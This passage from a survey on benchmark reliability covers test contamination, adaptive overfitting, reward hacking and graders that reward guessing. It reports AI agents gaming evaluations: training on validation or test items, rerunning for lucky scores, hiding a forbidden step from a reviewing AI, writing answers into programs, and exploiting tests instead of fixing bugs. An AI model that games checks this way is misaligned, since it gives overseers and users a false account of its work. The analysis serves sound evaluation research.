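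If these three benchmarks and HumanEval were scored only on their remaining items, ERNIE's average would be about 82, still higher than the other models' reported averages. That is probably too high. HumanEval has only six remaining problems, and a model may have seen an item in training without reciting it in this experiment. The leaked items may also differ in difficulty from the rest.

The strict definition of a leak can also miss exposure. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but more thorough tests, and its official solutions can be written differently. ERNIE reproduced nearly all of the HumanEval+ questions, but the correction lowers its score by only 6 points because the solutions did not match. In WinoGrande, by contrast, questions come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can often write the other. Qin and colleagues say these matches are not evidence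 of leakage, but the correction still counts them, and they account for about a third of the points that DeepSeek's model lost.

### Training on the test on purpose

Leaks found after the fact leave open how much the exposure helped. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, approached the problem from the other side by training models on test questions deliberately. They took a benchmark with separate training and test questions, trained one copy of a model on each set with reinforcement learning, and gave both copies the test. If T is the score of the copy trained on the test questions and S the score of the other, then

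Oracle Performance Gap = (T − S) / T.

A gap of 20%, for example, means that a model trained on other questions scores a fifth lower than one trained on the test itself. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B in per cent. HeadQA contains healthcare questions, and the other three benchmarks contain mathematics questions.

| Benchmark | No extra training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
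|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

For this model and a smaller one, the gap was between −0.8% and 1.1%. Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with another training method, with a Llama model, and on other tests, including medical and logic questions.

On HeadQA, the model gained 23 points on questions it had never practised, and practising on the test itself would have added almost nothing. The optimistic explanation is that the model learned something general. Chen and colleagues favour a less flattering one, that the training and test questions are so alike that new questions hardly test anything new. Either explanation would produce a near-zero gap between the two kinds of practice, so the gap is not evidence for one over the other.

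The training method also matters because the reward doesn't include the correct answer, so the model learns nothing from practising on a test question it always gets wrong. The copy trained on MATH's test questions still got about a quarter of them wrong, so it was far from having memorised them.

Supervised training, where the model learns to imitate given answers, produced much larger gaps, between 5% and 36%. In five of eight comparisons, the supervised model scored lower than the untrained model even after training on the test answers. This training had evidently damaged the models, so it is a poor standard for comparison, although Chen and colleagues treat its gaps as the normal difference between seen and unseen questions.

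A further experiment gives some support to the view that the questions are too alike. The researchers trained models on 2,000 closely related problems, then tested them on five groups of 80 problems, each less similar in meaning to the training problems than the one before. The larger model's gain from training shrank with each group, from 7.25 points on the most similar to a loss of 2.5 points on the least similar. That loss is only two problems out of 80, so the steady decline is better evidence than the loss itself.

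They also rewrote problems to replace a real rule with an invented one, such as a new order of operations. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, in some cases because it applied the ordinary rule anyway. Such habits could easily come from the initial training, so the fall is weak evidence about reward training in particular.

### Rewards that brought out memorised answers

If a model has memorised test answers but does not reliably produce them, reward training can raise its score by making it produce them more often. A clear rise in scores therefore does not rule out that the model had already seen the test, although Chen and colleagues took such a rise as a reason to think their starting models had not.

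There is good reason to suspect that the Qwen2.5 models had memorized test problems. In 2025, several teams reported that these models improved at mathematics even when trained with random or incorrect rewards, which should have taught them nothing. Wu and colleagues then tested for contamination (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025). Given the first 60% of the text of MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of them word for word. It completed none of the problems published after its release. Llama models, which rarely completed the MATH-500 problems, did not show similar gains from random rewards.

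Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards consistently improved Qwen's accuracy on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not. A model can therefore learn from reward training, but a higher MATH-500 score is weak evidence that a Qwen2.5 model has done so. The same doubt applies to the MATH results of Chen and colleagues and some of those of Wang and Heckel, who used the same family of models, although both teams saw similar patterns in Llama models.

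## Choosing models and agents repeatedly by the same score

A team can overfit a test without seeing any of its items. Each score provides a little information about the hidden answers, and a team that uses every score to decide what to try next gradually builds that information into its models, which is called adaptive overfitting. Picking the best of many finished models also favors those that scored well by chance, but each model has only one chance to get lucky. When each attempt builds on earlier scores, chance gains can accumulate from one attempt to the next.

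### What a score gives away

Suppose a developer settles on k models in advance and tests all of them on the same n items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result about the gap between a model's score on these items and its average score on an unlimited supply of similar ones:

chance that any of the k gaps exceeds ε ≤ 2k · e^(−2nε²).

With 50 models and 5,000 items, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 2.8 percentage points of its true value. With 5,000 models on the same items, the margin widens only to 3.5 points, so a developer can safely compare many models if it chose them all before scoring any of them.

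The formula adds up the risk for each model on the list, so the list can't depend on the test items. But if the developer designs its second model after seeing the first score, the list has to include the model it would have designed for each possible score. A test of 5,000 items has 5,001 possible scores, and each further attempt multiplies the list by that number. The table applies the formula to 50 attempts on such a test.

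| What the developer learns after each attempt | Models the list has to cover | Margin with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 50 | 2.8 points |
| Only whether the model beat the best so far | about 560 trillion | 6.1 points |
| The exact score | about 10¹⁸¹ | 20.5 points |

A 20-point margin is nearly useless. It describes the worst case, and most teams will do much better, but Blum and Hardt give an attack that shows the danger is real. A competitor who knows nothing about the subject repeatedly submits random answers to a test of yes-or-no questions. The competitor keeps the answer sheets that scored at least 50%, then answers each question by a majority vote among them. On average, these sheets are right slightly more often than chance on this particular test, and the vote combines their small advantages.

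With 500 questions and 500 random sheets, the combined sheet would score about 71% and the best single sheet about 57%. On new questions, both would get 50%. In general, with n questions, the false gain from the attack grows like √(k/n), whereas the gain from picking the best of k fixed models grows only like √(log k/n).

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest like those of Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle ranks competitors publicly on one part of the hidden data during the contest and uses the rest for the final ranking. The attack greatly improved the public score but left the final score at chance. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to prevent the attack. With 4,000 public items, the attack still works when the scores are off by as much as 1.6 points.

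### Telling competitors less

One defence is to reveal less about the held-out data each time a model is scored. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout, a program that controls the developer's access to the held-out data. The developer submits a model, and the program compares its average results on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, the program only confirms this. Otherwise, the model has overfitted to the training data, and the program reports the held-out average with random noise added.

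The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. Here it keeps any single test item from noticeably changing the program's answer, so the developer can't learn much about any item. The number of questions the program can answer reliably grows exponentially with the number of held-out items, as long as the developer's models overfit only a limited number of times. According to *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), that limit grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

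The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own method, is simpler and suits a leaderboard. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 1 point, a competitor can see at most about 100 new scores, however many models it submits. The error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. In the simulated attack, the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected by chance for a fixed set of random sheets.

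They also recomputed the rankings of a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's method, and the differences were not statistically significant. The contest had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when it isn't needed.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the Ladder by adding randomness. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten times as many test items now reduce the worst-case error by a factor of 2.5, compared with 2.2 before. But the Ladder assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a competitor uses ten accounts, the organiser needs about ten times as many items.

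Companies can get a similar advantage by entering many versions of one model. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4. A company that publishes only its best result benefits from luck, even if it learns nothing from the other results.

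### Why older benchmarks held up better than the theory

For most of the 2010s, researchers compared models on the same test images from ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. This repeated use should have made inflated scores likely. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate*, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

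The newest models kept their lead on the new images. They should have lost much of it if years of selection on the old images had caused the fall in accuracy, so the new images were probably just somewhat harder. The old scores overstated how accurate the models would be on new photographs, but newer models were still more accurate than older ones.

Kaggle contests allow a similar check, because the final ranking uses data on which contestants haven't seen their scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and final rankings of more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

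Blum and Hardt had already suggested one reason. A researcher who uses the test score only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last one is in effect using the Ladder, even if the website displays five decimal places. Other researchers have pointed out that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores are less likely to differ by chance. A test with many possible answers per question is also harder to attack, because a wrong answer reveals less about the right one.

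In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the reusable holdout and the Ladder, argues that benchmarks worked because researchers used them to rank models, and rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than scores do. In one study, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that was as unlike ImageNet as they could make it, apart from its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

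Hardt doesn't expect this stability to last for language models. ImageNet models were all trained on the same pictures, but language models have had different amounts of training for the test task. He and his colleagues propose evening this out before testing. Current benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, which can change for irrelevant reasons.

Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, while model B comes second on the first two and first on the third. A leads, with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models join, finishing behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average place worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of places would avoid this, but the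 result would then depend on how the leaderboard scales each task.

Hardt's third worry is that people are running out of ways to check models that are better than they are. AI judges favour models like themselves, and when a model is at least as good as its judge, even the best statistical correction reduces the number of human labels needed by no more than half. He writes that researchers got away with weak methods "mostly by sheer luck" and may not do so again. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, October 2026) summarised his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

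### An agent that sees only its scores

AI agents can now do the repeated testing. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) examined whether they overfit in practice as they could in theory. An agent running on Claude Opus tried to train the best possible model on each of eight datasets, which ranged from census records to image generation. It could train on one set of examples and ask for scores on a second, the validation set. The researchers withheld a third set from the agent.

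The agent's validation scores stayed close to its scores on the third set over as many as several hundred attempts, showing no overfitting. To find out why, the researchers had another AI agent summarise each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens, enough for a few abbreviated settings such as network size and training method. A fresh agent then received the summary and the training data, but no validation scores. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, its model matched the original or came within 5% of it. With an empty summary, the fresh agent only matched the first attempt.

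A message this short can hold few details about particular validation items, so most of what the first agent found must have been a recipe that works well in general. The argument depends on the fresh agent's background knowledge, since "use this training method" helps only an agent that knows the method. It also assumes that the language model had not memorised the validation data during its training. Bertran and colleagues consider such memorisation unlikely but can't rule it out, because the datasets are public.

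In another experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. On all eight datasets, it did as well as it had with exact scores, or slightly better. These one-bit answers also make a guarantee possible. With 5,000 validation items, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, about 14 million sequences of answers could lead to the final model, which gives a margin of 4.7 points. A sharper calculation for classification tasks reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the researchers observed even smaller gaps.

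The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and gave them direct access to the validation examples. On several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, which reward memorising. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on the third set. The agents had often trained on the validation examples.

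When fresh agents tried to reproduce these results from 128-token summaries, the false gains disappeared. The agents failed to reproduce the results of all 38 overfitted checkpoints and of six of the 64 that were not overfitted, so failed reproduction is a promising way to detect overfitting.

The 38 cases are weak evidence about adaptive overfitting. The runs combined the instruction, access to examples and easier conditions for memorising, so they don't show what the instruction alone would have done. An agent that trains on the validation examples is acting much like a developer who trains on a benchmark's items, and it doesn't need to use scores cleverly.

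### An agent that rewrites itself

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that uses two loops to select among versions of a research agent. In the inner loop, the research agent improves code for a set of tasks and receives a public score for each attempt. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The rewritten agent repeats the tasks with the same budget, and the system keeps the rewrite if its average score on private data is higher than that of any earlier version. The language models stay the same, so only the surrounding code can improve.

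In an eight-day run, AIDE² tested 99 rewrites and kept seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. Two other complete runs kept two and four rewrites.

The private data were hidden only from the research agent. The outer loop used them to make 99 choices, so the final score of 0.778 probably includes some luck. Part of the rise may also have come from code that the final agent added for one task. The private scoring program for that task abandoned all its test cases if one failed, and the added code prevented this. The fix was sensible, but it means an agent's code could affect how the system calculated its private score.

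Four outside benchmarks are better evidence because they played no part in the selection. They cover programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting, and the selection tasks included nothing like weather forecasting. The final agent improved on the original on all four, and matched or beat the engineers' agent on each. But the version from step 47 did better than the final one on the machine-learning competitions and the weather task. The second half of the run raised the grade without improving results on every outside benchmark, although some of these differences may be noise, since there were only three repetitions per task.

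The researchers also measured reward hacking on a kind of task the run had not used, speeding up small programs for graphics processors. An agent saw how fast its program ran in isolation. The researchers then used the program to train a real neural network and counted a hack if the apparent speedup did not carry over. The hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at the end of the run, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent.

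These rates come from 38 cases, so hacks fell from 21 to 12 overall, and the last step is a difference of only three. The overall improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites caused it. One plausible cause is a reminder, which the final agent includes in every request for code, that a hidden test will decide the score and that robust solutions are better. Another safeguard, a penalty for suspiciously high scores, never changed a choice.

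### Agents that train models to behave better

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to train a small language model out of ten failures, such as deception, flattery and giving in to requests for harmful help. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test items.

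For each benchmark, the program calculates how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new model has closed. The agents' target is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the m-th root of the product of all m fractions. Suppose one method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, and another closes 50% on each. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 63% to 50%, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 50% to 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. The geometric mean therefore penalises neglecting one benchmark to raise the others more than an ordinary average does.

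A method must also pass a check of the trained model's general knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions. It fails if the 95% confidence interval of the trained model's score on any of the three lies entirely below the original model's interval. The check can miss a small decline, and it doesn't measure other abilities.

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never heard of. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better for almost every failure in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

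A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden step from the AI that reviewed their plans. The researchers excluded all of these attempts. Only one had reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that was already good.

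Chen and colleagues warn that the winning score is biased upwards even without cheating, because it is the best of about 150 noisy results. This affects their comparison with 28 human researchers. The agents beat the researchers' ideas, but each researcher had only one try. The bias matters less for the held-out benchmark, where they had not selected among results before comparing with the original model.

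### Why some of these loops generalised

Task variety has the clearest support, because Chen and colleagues changed it within one experiment and the gains stopped generalising when the agents had only a single benchmark. A trick that works on one test rarely works on four with different questions and formats. AIDE² likewise selected agents on three families of tasks, but nobody has rerun it with only one family.

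PostTrainBench, by Rank and others, gives an agent a small base model, one graphics processor and ten hours to raise the model's score on one named benchmark. In the early results, the agents' models scored far lower on average than the versions that the original developers had trained for general use, but one of them scored higher on a test of calling software functions. Ten hours of work aimed at a single benchmark can therefore produce a higher score on it than much broader training does, and that score doesn't show what the model can do elsewhere. Some agents also trained on the test items, or downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own.

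Keeping the test set used for scoring away from the agent prevents the crudest of these shortcuts. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first gave agents the original code and data of published scientific benchmarks, including the test sets. On 5 of 12 tasks the agents gamed the evaluation, for example by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test set or writing the answers into the program. The researchers then cleaned up the tasks, withheld the test sets, and had one separate agent do the scoring and another look for misconduct. The agents still improved on the best published result on all 20 benchmarks, and the auditors flagged no run. Because several things changed at once, withholding the test sets may not fully explain the improvement in conduct.

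In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents that saw exact scores generalised as well as agents that got one-bit answers. Limited feedback therefore explains less of the agents' generalisation than the theory might suggest, since the agents with exact scores evidently weren't using the extra digits to overfit. Restricting feedback is still useful because it gives a guarantee with little downside.

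The large validation sets in that study probably helped too. Each had at least 5,000 examples, so chance errors were about a third as large as on a benchmark of 500 tasks, such as SWE-bench Verified. An agent that keeps every apparent improvement on the smaller benchmark will keep many that are due to chance.

All of these loops were also short, with at most several hundred attempts. On a yes-or-no test with 5,000 items, the attack with random answer sheets would gain about 5 points from 300 submissions, but it would reach about 99% with 100,000. An agent would have to combine its results in a similar way to inflate its score as much, and none of these agents did. But while 100,000 submissions would exhaust any human team, an agent is limited mainly by their cost.

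## What the grader does not check

Even if a benchmark's tasks are new and secret and each model gets only one attempt, the grader may give full marks to an answer that nobody wanted. One reason is omission, where nothing in the score depends on some quality, such as readability in SWE-bench. The other is deception, where the grader gives marks for a quality that the answer lacks. A patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug has deceived the grader, whether or not the model had any such aim. (OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified mostly found the opposite fault, tests that reject good fixes.)

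### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks don't check whether a model is honest about its uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and nothing from admitting ignorance, so it scores higher on average if it always guesses.

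Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that admits when it is unsure, and a Model B that is the same except that it guesses instead. B scores higher, so a developer who selects by score will choose B. Reinforcement learning with the same marking has a similar effect, because it rewards some guesses but never "I don't know". Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but perhaps less than for a fair answer containing factual errors.

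A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told to always answer, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% to 20.2%), so its lower score came from declining to answer.

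OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, so developers don't always follow the incentive. Kalai and colleagues prove that the marking rewards guessing, but they don't measure how much hallucination it causes. They also argue that some errors would arise without any benchmark. If a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, they expect the base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

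### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. For a model with 30% confidence, the expected score from guessing is then 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so it does better to decline. The table gives the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence.

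| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 30% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67% confidence. The 2026 version mostly uses an equivalent rule in which errors earn 0 and "I don't know" earns t points. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

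Earlier versions of the American SAT penalized guessing. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do the same and to state the confidence threshold in every question, so that one model can adjust when it answers and do best under every penalty. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often declines to answer will do best under some penalties, and a model that guesses more will do best under others.

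### Whether models respond to the penalty

Announcing the rule has some effect on leading models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four declined more questions as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 when it was not told about the penalty and 0.18 when it was. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

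The same experiment examined whether different marking would change what developers adopt, using a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. Under an announced penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. It also raised scores slightly when the announced penalty was zero, but there it picked the better of the two answers instead of declining, so it was a different method.

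Smaller models may respond to the wording and ignore the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, though a higher threshold should have increased it.

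Moon tested whether the models barely reacted to the threshold because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. Even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct and asked only whether to give it, they scored about 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. So a model that often says "I don't know" may not have weighed its confidence against the penalty.

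Moon's review of earlier work describes mixed results for other models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), large models declined more questions as the threshold rose but did not follow it closely, and GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models declined about the same share of questions whatever the penalty.

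In an early attempt by Wu and others to train with the penalty as the reward, the model hallucinated about equally often whatever threshold t the prompt gave. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace this failure to how GRPO, a common training method, scales rewards. GRPO takes several attempts at the same question, subtracts their average reward from each, and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers and declines once. With t = 0.5 the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, and with t = 0.9 they are −9, −9, −9 and 0. After scaling, both sets become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect on training as a penalty of 1. The size of the penalty can matter only when the attempts include a correct answer, a wrong answer and a declined one, and such groups were rare.

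He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where the penalties would otherwise have dominated training. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer everything, it was nearly as accurate as a model with ordinary right-or-wrong training (57.4% against 58.2%), so learning to decline reduced its ability only slightly.

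The results were much worse on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge. Averaged over the thresholds, the accuracy of the model's answers fell 38 points short of the target, compared with 39 points for ordinary training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the same rule, cautions that the rule gives a model an incentive to decline but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

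The rule itself is also open to objection. Real users rarely state a threshold, a limitation acknowledged in the 2026 version of the argument. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing everywhere else. Sorting every reply into correct, wrong or declined is also crude. A date that is off by a day is penalized as much as an invented one, and it is unclear how to score a useful hedge such as "probably in the autumn". But ordinary marking has most of the same faults and also gives no credit for declining.

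### Tests that check one feature at a time

Software tests can cover every feature of a program without checking how the features work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap with 30 programming tasks for AI agents. The tasks range from about 1,500 lines of code to about 110,000 for the core of an operating system. The agent sees a full description of the program and an average of 59 tests, each checking a single feature. The researchers then run about 93 hidden tests that combine the same features and require nothing beyond the description.

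In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining two tables and for grouping rows. Each part worked alone, but the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Nearly all the agents' visible scores were close to perfect, so they could not distinguish good programs from bad ones. Stronger models did clearly better on the hidden tests, but even the strongest scored lower on them than on the visible tests. This gap tended to grow with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000 lines. Size was only a rough guide, and some small tasks also had notable gaps.

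Zhao and colleagues then showed the agents some tests that combined features. On the database task, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9, presumably because the agents could build a coherent program once the tests required one. On a compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some combinations of features were too hard for the agents even when the tests covered them.

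Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so a conscientious programmer might also do worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. That weakens Zhao and colleagues' decision to call the difference a "reward hacking gap" and to treat any positive gap as gaming. They themselves describe the database failures as unintended, and found deliberate exploits to be rare. The gap is a good measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but it doesn't show why.

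### Patches that maintainers would turn down

People judge code by more than whether it passes tests, including hidden ones. In March 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published a study of how often project maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches to their own projects, without knowing who or what had written each one. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

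Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

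Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that were rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, which the tests do not measure. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

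Acceptance rose over time, but apparently by about 10 percentage points a year less than the benchmark score. METR calls the evidence for this difference weak, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release. If the difference is real, the benchmark score overstated how much the newer models had improved, though they were still better than the old ones.

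METR concludes only that a score of 60% does not mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues unaided. It warns against concluding that the models could not have written acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches.

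METR also notes that newer models might do better. SpecBench tested some of these, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and found that their visible scores still overstated their work. But its agents built whole programs from scratch, so its results can't show whether maintainers would now accept more small patches.

### A reward for format alone

The models in these coding studies differ in many ways, but a very small experiment isolates the effect of the reward. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, on 100 school arithmetic problems. The prompt asked it to work step by step and put the final answer between two markers. In one run, the reward depended only on whether the markers were there.

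The share of correctly formatted responses rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while the share of correct answers fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of both changes came in the first 20 of the 100 training steps, by which point formatting had risen to 0.968 and accuracy had fallen to 0.060.

A second run rewarded any response that contained the right number and ignored the markers. Accuracy, based on the last number in each response, rose from 0.258 to 0.335, while correct formatting fell from 0.390 to 0.062. In a third run, the reward gave a weight of 0.7 to the right number and 0.3 to the format. Accuracy rose to 0.325 and formatting to 0.838. Rewarding both improved accuracy almost as much as rewarding the number alone, so better accuracy did not require worse formatting.

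In the first two runs, the side effects on the unrewarded quality were severe. But each run happened only once, on a tiny model, so the exact figures mean little. The model may still have been able to do arithmetic after the fall to 0.025. It may have stopped working through the problems because a response with no working earned the same reward.

### Graders that give marks for the wrong thing

The second run's reward also had a fault of the other kind. Its grader measured correctness badly, whereas the format reward did not measure it at all. The grader could accept a response that had the right number in its working but ended with a wrong answer. In a check of 500 responses, it accepted 192, and 57 of those had the wrong final answer.

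METR's rejected patches include both kinds of failure. Maintainers turned down some working patches for their style, which the tests did not check. Other patches passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. A stricter test of the repair would catch only the second kind.

Selection makes deception more likely, because a program that exploits the tests can outscore an honest attempt. In one SpecBench run, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden tests. The search then replaced it with a program that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden tests. Any reviewer could see that the second program was useless as a compiler, but the search ranked programs only by their visible scores.

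This kind of reward hacking also affects published coding benchmarks. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that scores fell when the coding company Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro under conditions that made it harder to find existing fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, dropped from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point, so the original conditions would have exaggerated Opus 4.8's lead over it by at least 13 points.

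An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had found the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts, far more than the fall in its score would suggest. The model could probably have solved most of those tasks honestly. Some of the fall may have come from the model losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. How often a model takes shortcuts therefore doesn't show how much its score depends on them, although the habit may matter for how it behaves elsewhere.

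## How far gains reach beyond the benchmark

Suppose training raises a model's programming score by 20 points, but its users notice no improvement in their own work. The developer may have focused on raising the score instead of improving the model for that work (substitution), or the model may have gained real skills that don't help with it (missing spillover). Or the model may have learned the benchmark without getting better at programming, in which case the score is a poor measure. Users couldn't tell these problems apart from the results they see, but each needs a different remedy.

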